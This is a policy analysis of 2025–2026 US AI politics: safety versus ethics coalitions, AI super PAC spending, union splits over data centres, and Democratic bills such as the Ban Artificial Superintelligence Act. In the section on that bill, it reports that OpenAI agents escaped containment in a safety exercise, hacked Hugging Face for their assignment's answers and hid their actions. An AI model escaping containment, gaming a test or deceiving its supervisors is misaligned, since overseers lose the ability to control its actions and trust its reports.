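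The organisers kept the New Orleans discussions confidential, so it isn't clear whether anybody proposed a principle on discrimination. The 94 percent figure may explain why such a principle would have failed. If nearly everyone had to approve each item, conservatives who regarded "algorithmic discrimination" as a code word for diversity policy could easily have kept it out. Toscano and Bannon did not need to demand anything, because a drafter who wanted their signatures could guess what they would reject.

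Some of the remaining principles would still help the ethics camp. If hospitals and employers could not use AI "as a liability shield", a patient whom biased software had turned away would know whom to sue. Under another principle, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm and who was responsible. But neither principle would make a company look for unequal results before anybody complained, which is the duty the ethics camp lost in Colorado and in the federal rules.

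Maréchal said people in progressive organisations told her they could work with the safety camp and "guide them to care just as much about the discrimination". She thought this was impossible because one of the two problems did not exist. ARI's later decision to sign the civil rights groups' letter to House Democrats that July partly contradicts her. But no conservative organisation had to sign that letter, and safety groups have not got similar demands on discrimination into a text that Bannon or the Institute for Family Studies also endorsed.

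Hanna said on the podcast that California's SB 1047 had "foreclosed" policy on discrimination, labour and data transparency in 2024. The record doesn't support this. Newsom signed a law on training data that autumn, and a bill on automated decisions stalled both in 2024 and in 2025, after SB 1047 had failed.

### Who would enforce the rules

*Spitfire News* also asked who would enforce the laws these coalitions wanted. Trump's administration would enforce a federal law, and officials such as Governor Ron DeSantis would enforce many of the state laws. The newsletter argued that Democrats supply votes but "the left rarely gets a say" in what happens next.

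Age checks are the best example. DeSantis proposed a Florida "AI Bill of Rights", which would bar children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. To comply, a company would need to know which users are children, perhaps by collecting everyone's official identification or estimating ages from photographs of their faces. Hackers have already stolen such data from tens of thousands of people. Maréchal adds that American agencies often buy information from data brokers when they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain it, and she expects the current government to use it against its opponents.

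She accepts that a better checking service could tell a website only whether someone is over 18, and then delete the rest of the data. But she objects that no federal law requires this, so most companies will choose whatever is cheapest.

Humans First campaigned for the Florida bill, which passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote on it. At the Manhattan town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Probably few of them knew that the group supported a bill that might require more surveillance. Allen dismissed this concern with one rude word when the newsletter's reporter raised it.

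The Future of Life Institute also worked with DeSantis. In March 2026 he told state agencies to cooperate with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for Floridians to report harm from AI companions. Neither requires anyone to prove their age, so Maréchal's criticism applies much less to this partnership than to the bill.

The same worry applies to the safety camp's most important demand. The activists who wrote to Trump in May wanted to give power over new models to the government that had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier. An official with the power to approve models could hold one back because its maker had criticised the president, and claim the reason was safety. Courts might eventually object, as one did in Anthropic's case, but a company could lose months of sales first. Published tests and a quick right of appeal would reduce the risk, but a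 letter from loyal allies of the president was unlikely to dwell on such details.

### Child safety and the ethics camp's own partners

Groups close to the ethics camp made similar alliances before the safety camp did. Fairplay, a children's group, and Mothers Against Media Addiction have campaigned for years for the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn wrote with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, spoke of "strange bedfellows" two years before McCoy said nearly the same. Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies both endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration.

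The research institutes at the centre of the ethics camp, such as AI Now and DAIR, have done less to court populist conservatives. The 2025 letters they signed against preemption mentioned harm to children but had no identifiable conservative signatories. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, split from their allies over the Kids Online Safety Act. They opposed it because they feared that officials would use it to suppress lawful speech, including information for gay and transgender teenagers.

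Hawley and Blumenthal's partnership came closest to combining child safety with frontier safety. In autumn 2025 they introduced one bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors and another to require developers of the most advanced models to submit them for testing by the Energy Department. Neither bill dealt with discrimination, and neither had become law a year later, although Hawley is one of the best-known populists in the Senate and his party controlled it.

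## How did industry and safety money affect the two camps?

In 2026, politicians who wanted to regulate AI had to consider whether doing so would hurt them at the next election. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry had launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees to back candidates who favoured light regulation. Safety advocates set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later, and the AI company Anthropic became its largest known donor. The ethics camp had no equivalent network. Its research and advocacy groups relied mostly on foundation grants, which by law cannot pay for election campaigns.

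### The industry turns against regulation

In 2023 the largest AI companies said they wanted regulation. A 2025 account by the AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation "essential" at a Senate hearing, and that fifteen months later his company was lobbying against California's SB 1047. AI Now considers the bill narrow and takes the industry's fierce opposition to it as evidence that its earlier support for regulation was superficial. It also argues that companies dropped the subject as power moved to people who opposed regulation. But OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump's election, so his return can't fully explain the change. Companies may also have been more willing to support regulation in general than a specific bill that could cost them money.

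The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counts 307 lobbyists working for a group of technology companies, including OpenAI, in the first three months of 2026, though many presumably worked on taxes or government contracts as well as AI. Trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied against state rules, and industry allies such as Americans for Prosperity wrote to Congress in favour of preemption. AI companies and executives were also among the donors who gave millions of dollars to Trump's inauguration, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

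The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, noted that much of Trump's AI Action Plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points. The overlap is weak evidence of the lobbyists' influence, because David Sacks and other advisers already agreed with the industry before they took office.

### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It must name its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. Super PACs emerged after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

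Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors. Such a nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then lists only the nonprofit as the source. Americans call this "dark money".

### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on election filings. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. Leading the Future's lead committee funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation.

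Four people gave about $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported receiving. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, and the Brockmans gave as individuals.

The network said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported. But the lead committee's first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) listed receipts of $50.3 million for almost the same period. By April, the network's announced total was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check the announced totals because they include money raised by nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

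By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $37.6 million in 50 races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million attacking a single candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. WYSU (2026) reported that the network also funded a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Meta set up its own super PACs. The Reform Compass counts at least four, including Forge the Future and the American Technology Excellence Project, and puts their combined funds at more than $65 million. Meta did not announce several of them, and they became known only through disclosure filings. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, had recorded only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's super PACs as of 22 June. They concentrate on state elections, which trackers of federal filings largely miss.

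### Public First and its unnamed donors

Public First has a super PAC for each party, both run by former members of Congress. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) runs the Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart of Utah runs the Republican one, Defending Our Values. A third super PAC supports both parties, and the parent organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action.

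The nonprofit Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In February, Anthropic (2026) gave as one reason for its gift the danger that powerful AI systems might escape their users' control, which is the safety camp's central argument. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July. Public First Action is not allowed to use either gift to influence an election. This restriction has a limited effect, because the group can pay for polling and issue campaigns with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

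Most of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in spring 2026 that at least $5.5 million had passed from the nonprofit to the super PACs. Anthropic's money could not be used for this, so the $5.5 million must have come from people who had not identified themselves. By the end of September the nonprofit had given Jobs and Democracy PAC alone about $15.4 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. *Transformer* found the anonymity ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, and noted that Leading the Future named the donors behind its super PACs. But it later emerged that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

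Most direct donors to the bipartisan super PAC work in AI. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several researchers at his company, Anthropic. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. He told *Transformer* that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular".

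Public First spent $23.3 million in 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Carson had planned on 50 to 60 races. More than half of the money supported Bores, but $6.5 million supported Republicans. In a comment under *Transformer*'s article, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused the group of funding Trump loyalists with no real commitment to AI safety and of alienating possible allies on the left by intervening in contentious primaries.

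### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group had opposed his original bill and then accepted the weaker version that became law, but still called his views extreme.

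The network's choice to oppose Bores makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to get a friendlier member of Congress. The district is overwhelmingly Democratic, and Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, also saw it as a warning. He pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, citing what he called threats to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation.

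Think Big focused its attack advertisements more on immigration than on AI. It accused Bores of profiting from work that Palantir, a data analysis company, did for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores had worked at Palantir, but said he quit during Trump's first term because of that work. Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. So an accelerationist network used one of the ethics camp's main concerns, government surveillance of migrants, against a politician known for frontier safety.

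Public First entered the race in February with $450,000, when Bores's opponents had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Its help exposed him to a new attack from Leading the Future, which said he was Anthropic's candidate, and rivals repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. *Transformer* also reported that a watchdog group was worried about possible illegal coordination between his campaign and another super PAC, DREAM NYC.

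Lasher won on 23 June, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* reported, and Bores came second. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, about 42 percent of their primary spending. Citation Needed's profile puts Public First's share at $13.2 million, while *Transformer*'s tracker, which runs to December, puts it at $15 million.

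The two AI networks therefore spent considerably more supporting Bores than opposing him, and he still lost. Lasher had strong advantages, including endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and from Michael Bloomberg, as Nichols (2026) noted before the vote in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*. The attacks may have decided a close race, but nobody has shown that they did.

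Carson had said before the primary that Lasher was also very good on AI, so "we win either way". But the result still helped the accelerationists if other legislators concluded that writing an AI bill had kept Bores out of Congress. There is no obvious sign of this in the states, and Illinois enacted its stricter frontier-safety law thirteen days after the primary. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

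### What the money achieved in November

After the primaries, the networks avoided difficult races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races as of a few days before the vote. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

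Its biggest bet on a close race was the $4.8 million that two of its committees spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

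AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anger about data centres. Neither network deserves much credit or blame for the national swing.

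Win rates are a poor guide to influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake raised its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who were certain to win. White also argues that super PACs get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, and that losses reduce this fear. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to threaten a few members of the new Congress.

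### Foundation money for the ethics camp

Ethics, civil rights and labour groups get most of their outside funding for AI work from older foundations. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million pledge covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Unions also have members' dues and spend heavily on elections, but they don't report their AI spending separately.

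The safety camp's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If the Humanity AI foundations keep their promise, the ethics camp's old complaint that safety advocates are much richer will need qualifying, since safety donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade. But some of Humanity AI's money will pay for work in schools and the arts that has little to do with discrimination or surveillance.

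| Source of money | Raised or promised | Known spending on candidates | Why the figures are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million, by its own account; $80.8 million in filings | $37.6 million | The higher figure includes nonprofits with undisclosed donors |
| Public First | $80 million by June 2026, by its own account, then $20 million more from Anthropic | $23.3 million | Most of the money went to the nonprofit, and adding up the super PACs' receipts counts transfers twice |
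| Meta's committees | More than $65 million | $1.9 million by 22 June | Federal trackers miss most spending on state elections |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | None | It is a promise, and covers much besides AI policy |

The legal restrictions matter more than the totals. A private foundation can pay a civil rights group to study biased hiring software, but it cannot pay for an advertisement supporting a senator who wants to ban that software. An Anthropic researcher with valuable shares, however, can give $1 million to a super PAC. A member of Congress who sponsors a frontier-safety bill can therefore hope for Public First's help if Leading the Future attacks, while the sponsor of a bill on algorithmic discrimination has no comparable backer. The difference may grow because Anthropic, which is worth close to $1 trillion, plans to sell shares to the public, which would make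 it easier for its staff to turn their holdings into donations.

### Did the attacks push the camps together?

Bores said that everyone who supported AI regulation, "from AI safety advocates to progressive activists", had united behind him. Cohen's explanation of his gift shows that Leading the Future also prompted safety donors to give. Public First's organisers attributed a surge in their fundraising to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks.

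Progressive groups also campaigned against the AI industry's political spending. According to Common Dreams, Demand Progress built a website, AI Money Watch, to track Leading the Future's spending, and accused billionaire executives of trying to kill safeguards against dangerous chatbots. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* described the industry's committees as a threat to jobs, children's safety and civil rights.

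Safety and civil rights groups signed their first joint letter against preemption in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future existed, so its money cannot have caused the alliance between the camps. The two progressive groups that tracked the super PACs had already been fighting technology companies for years, and neither belongs to the core of the ethics camp. There is little sign that AI Now, DAIR or the main civil rights organisations took part in the fight over Bores, and many of them were not allowed to because they are charities.

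### Did Anthropic's money make ethics advocates more suspicious?

Safety donors gave the cause of reducing catastrophic risk an advantage in elections, but the money came too late to explain most of the safety camp's laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Public First was active, and Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months before Anthropic's first gift. Any benefit is more likely to appear in Congress from January 2027.

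The ethics camp's suspicion also predates the super PACs. In 2025, AI Now repeated the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and added that philanthropists' and governments' interest in the subject had strengthened the industry's ties to government. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic helped shape it. AI Now also accused Anthropic of wavering over SB 1047, and objected to an early version of California's SB 813 because a company could have used a safety certificate to defend itself against lawsuits.

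Election spending gave critics a new argument. The Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, counts Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz as part of one "influence operation" that had given more than $180 million. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its own business, which is close to what Sacks has said. The Campaign Legal Center's total combines money from a network that wants to override state AI laws and one that opposes doing so without adequate federal safeguards. But the objection that a few rich people decide which candidates voters hear about applies to both. Carson replied that two "philosophical movements" were fighting, each with wealthy supporters, and that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

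It is harder to show that this spending damaged relations between the camps. Public Citizen campaigns against what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs, and its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts Leading the Future among them. Yet Public Citizen and Common Cause, which has long campaigned against big money in politics, signed the September 2026 letter on frontier safety that Carson's ARI published. None of the ethics and civil rights groups missing from that letter has blamed Anthropic's money.

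## Which AI concerns won the attention of Democrats?

Democrats controlled neither chamber of Congress in 2025 or 2026, so they could not pass an AI law by themselves, but they could choose which problems to campaign on and what to do if they won. Civil rights groups asked them to outlaw algorithmic discrimination, unions wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI, and safety advocates wanted the government to control the most powerful models. Each group found Democratic sponsors, but by September 2026 the AI measure with the best chance of passing Congress was about electricity costs.

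### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in September 2024. That November he told the Senate that 54 more organisations had endorsed it, including "some of the biggest labor unions in the country", according to the Congressional Record (2024). Government Executive (2025) reports that the bill was still in committee when that Congress ended. Markey and Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, reintroduced it on 2 December 2025.

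The bill's supporters argue that AI spreads and hides existing discrimination. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference said in a statement published by the office of Rep. Summer Lee, one of the bill's sponsors, that biased systems keep qualified people out of jobs, housing and health care every day, and wrongly send others to jail. According to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), the bill would ban the development and use of AI tools that discriminate, require independent audits and give legal protection to people the tools harm. It would also let people choose to have a human, rather than an algorithm, make the final decision.

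These duties go further than those in Colorado's original law, which required impact assessments but no outside audit. But the choice of enforcer is a weakness. Markey and Clarke assigned enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which seven months later proposed to treat some changes made to satisfy state discrimination laws as deception.

Office of Sen. Markey's *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes* contains statements from 26 organisations. Most are civil rights, disability, consumer or media groups, but the list also includes one union, the Writers Guild of America East, and the children's group Common Sense Media. None specialises in catastrophic risk, although one governance group, the Value Alliance, compared AI to nuclear power stations. The AI Civil Rights Act had nearly two dozen cosponsors when it was reintroduced, according to Fontaine (2025), or about a tenth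 of House Democrats.

### What unions wanted

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published its demands in October 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), union leaders asked for worker input while companies research and develop AI, and for negotiated protections when employers introduce it. At the federation's convention the following June, delegates considered *Resolution 7* (2026), which lists "a voice on the job" among the things that make a job good.

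Unions worry mainly about employers' power. Even if a scheduling program treated every race alike and stayed under human control, a warehouse could use it to cut hours or watch workers every minute. This is why the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends more bargaining power, whereas a civil rights lawyer would start with an audit.

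Congressional Democrats had already written bills on some of these concerns. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in 2023, would restrict workplace surveillance and make employers disclose it. The No Robot Bosses Act, also from 2023, would stop employers from relying only on software for decisions such as hiring and firing, and would require testing for discrimination. In November 2025 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Their bill would give the government better figures on job losses but would not prevent them.

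The labour and civil rights agendas overlap a good deal. Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat who backed the House versions of both 2023 bills, also cosponsored the AI Civil Rights Act.

### From testing to prohibition

Safety advocates had proposals for Democrats ranging from compulsory tests to an outright ban. The main testing bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days. Developers could not release a model without giving the department details of its training and design, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

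That is much tougher than any state frontier-safety law, but few senators cosponsored the bill. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee.

### Sanders tries to combine the appeals

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, focused first on jobs. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace almost 100 million American jobs within ten years. They used ChatGPT to judge which occupations machines could take over, so the estimate deserves little confidence as a forecast. Sanders used it to argue for a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

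On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and fair. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) called the proposal a marker for the populist left. The sponsors reasoned that companies need ever more computing power to train and run better models, so limiting data centres would slow AI development.

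The bill combined almost every complaint about AI. The official text from the U.S. Congress opens with findings that include executives' predictions about replacing human labour and Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to stop companies from releasing products that threaten working families, "our privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity". According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), data centres also could not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment. Local people would need the power to reject them, and builders would have to use union labour and receive no taxpayer subsidies.

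Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also cited the 2023 pause letter in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Ethics advocates had attacked that letter, but two leading progressives now used it to support a bill that also demanded civil rights protections.

In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His next major bill dealt only with catastrophic risks.

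### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They wanted to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their announcement referred to the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

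The sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and news reports on the final bill describe these main provisions:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in most areas, or that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- Companies would have to pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.
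- After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.
- The department would watch for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal.
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".
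- The United States would seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent it elsewhere.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the pause's threshold as 10^25. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, and by outside estimates OpenAI exceeded the lower threshold with GPT-4 in 2023. The pause would therefore affect many more developers than the state laws do. Casar said the pause would not stop all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

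The bill's definitions cause more trouble. When the sponsors announced the bill, they defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but reports on the introduced version mention only exceeding it. Even under the narrower wording, a court would have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the AI with. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already tried to deceive the people supervising them. If read literally, the rule would cover systems that companies were using in 2026, and in November the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued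 that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress, but progressives saw it as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic candidates in the next presidential election, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

### Who endorsed the ban?

The bill's first endorsements came from inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought AI development on its current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch asked its supporters to lobby for the bill and attacked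 "dirty AI data centers".

Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call mentions a union or civil rights group among the supporters, though some may have signed on, since reporters rarely print complete lists of endorsers. But the bill offered these groups little. The sponsors' summary lists no provision on discrimination, wages, layoffs or surveillance, issues that either the endorsers of Markey's bill or the AFL-CIO had asked Congress to address.

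Not all safety organisations supported the ban either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach". He had worked hard to win over Republicans, and a ban written by two of the most left-wing members of Congress would not have helped.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), gave the clearest sign of union support for the safety camp's ideas. In VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". On 1 December 2026, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards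 were in place. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities.

She argued partly on labour grounds, complaining that the race to build AI took too little account of workers' economic security. In September, the union she leads had asked the Treasury secretary to investigate whether the industry's debts endangered union members' pensions. She did not reject AI in general. The union trains teachers to use it in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it came to support one of the safety camp's strongest demands. She had also attended an event where Sanders presented his data-centre moratorium, but she said the union did not support that bill.

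### Data centres divide the unions

Most people who oppose data centres are worried about their own neighbourhoods. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and thinks unions could have turned this opposition into a wider campaign against AI. Unions held back because some of their members build the data centres.

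Private construction other than homes and data centres shrank by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026. In July, spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction. One electricians' union in Northern Virginia took on hundreds of new apprentices. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and then a labour agreement for a large OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan.

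Those unions were powerful in state legislatures as well as Washington. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, struggled to win colleagues' support for her data centre bill because unions backed a competing bill that she considered weaker (Fortune, 2026). Union members also attended council meetings in large numbers. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained that they had bullied local people.

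Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had tried to satisfy the building trades by requiring union labour, but that requirement doesn't help electricians while construction is banned. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that union leaders at the AFL-CIO's June convention rejected the moratorium. One of them, Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, thought companies could build data centres responsibly. She also criticised cautious Democrats, saying that an executive order on AI from Gavin Newsom offered "just more research" when workers needed action.

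Other unions disagreed with the builders. AFSCME, the public employees' union, discussed the strain on water supplies in *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution for its August convention. In September Tyler Turner, the head of the office workers' union, argued that labour should unite against data-centre construction because of the technology it makes possible. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) had reported in June that the AFL-CIO was approaching a possible turning point over the issue, but by December its members still had no common position.

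The split helps explain why few unions would want to endorse a ban on superintelligence. A long pause in training would probably reduce demand for new data centres, and so reduce work for the building trades, even though Sanders and Casar did not propose to stop construction.

### Democrats who wanted something milder

Many Democrats wanted to regulate AI without stopping it. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, created a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. He chose Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina to lead it alongside two senior committee Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The commission's name suggests its founders wanted good relations with the industry, but its leaders rejected the Great American AI Act, and Lieu promised a Democratic framework.

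The party's leadership supports the commission, so the number of the Leadership Conference's July demands that enter that framework will show the ethics camp's influence more clearly than the number of cosponsors on Markey's bill.

Gottheimer also wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Common Dreams contrasts the act's voluntary guidelines with Sanders's ban. Lori Trahan took a different approach in the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republicans, and Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted Trump to negotiate "basic inspections and safety standards" with China. These Democrats all accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagreed with Sanders and Casar about whether companies should have to stop.

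Possible presidential candidates also moved to regulate AI. In the week Sanders introduced his ban, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI. A few days earlier, Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. In June, union leaders had complained that possible candidates were offering workers too little.

### What voters worried about

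Polls give politicians limited help in ranking concerns about AI, because most pollsters ask about one concern at a time. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, 56 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, and nearly as many, 55 percent, were as concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. In June 2025, Pew asked another 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. "More concerned" was the most common answer among supporters of both parties, chosen by 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans.

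In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 53 percent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Cappelletti reports that Democrats accounted for much of the increase. In its September poll, Reuters asked about serious harm from AI, a category that could include both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that escapes its developer's control.

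These percentages are a poor way to rank the concerns, since someone who worries about biased software may care much more about rent. The Seismic Foundation's ranking, which puts existential risk last, is a better guide to priorities, but it came out before the break-in at Hugging Face. None of these surveys ranks bias, jobs, child safety and catastrophe against one another for Democratic voters. They do show that Democrats had many AI worries to appeal to and no obvious reason to choose only one.

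### Electricity bills reach the floor

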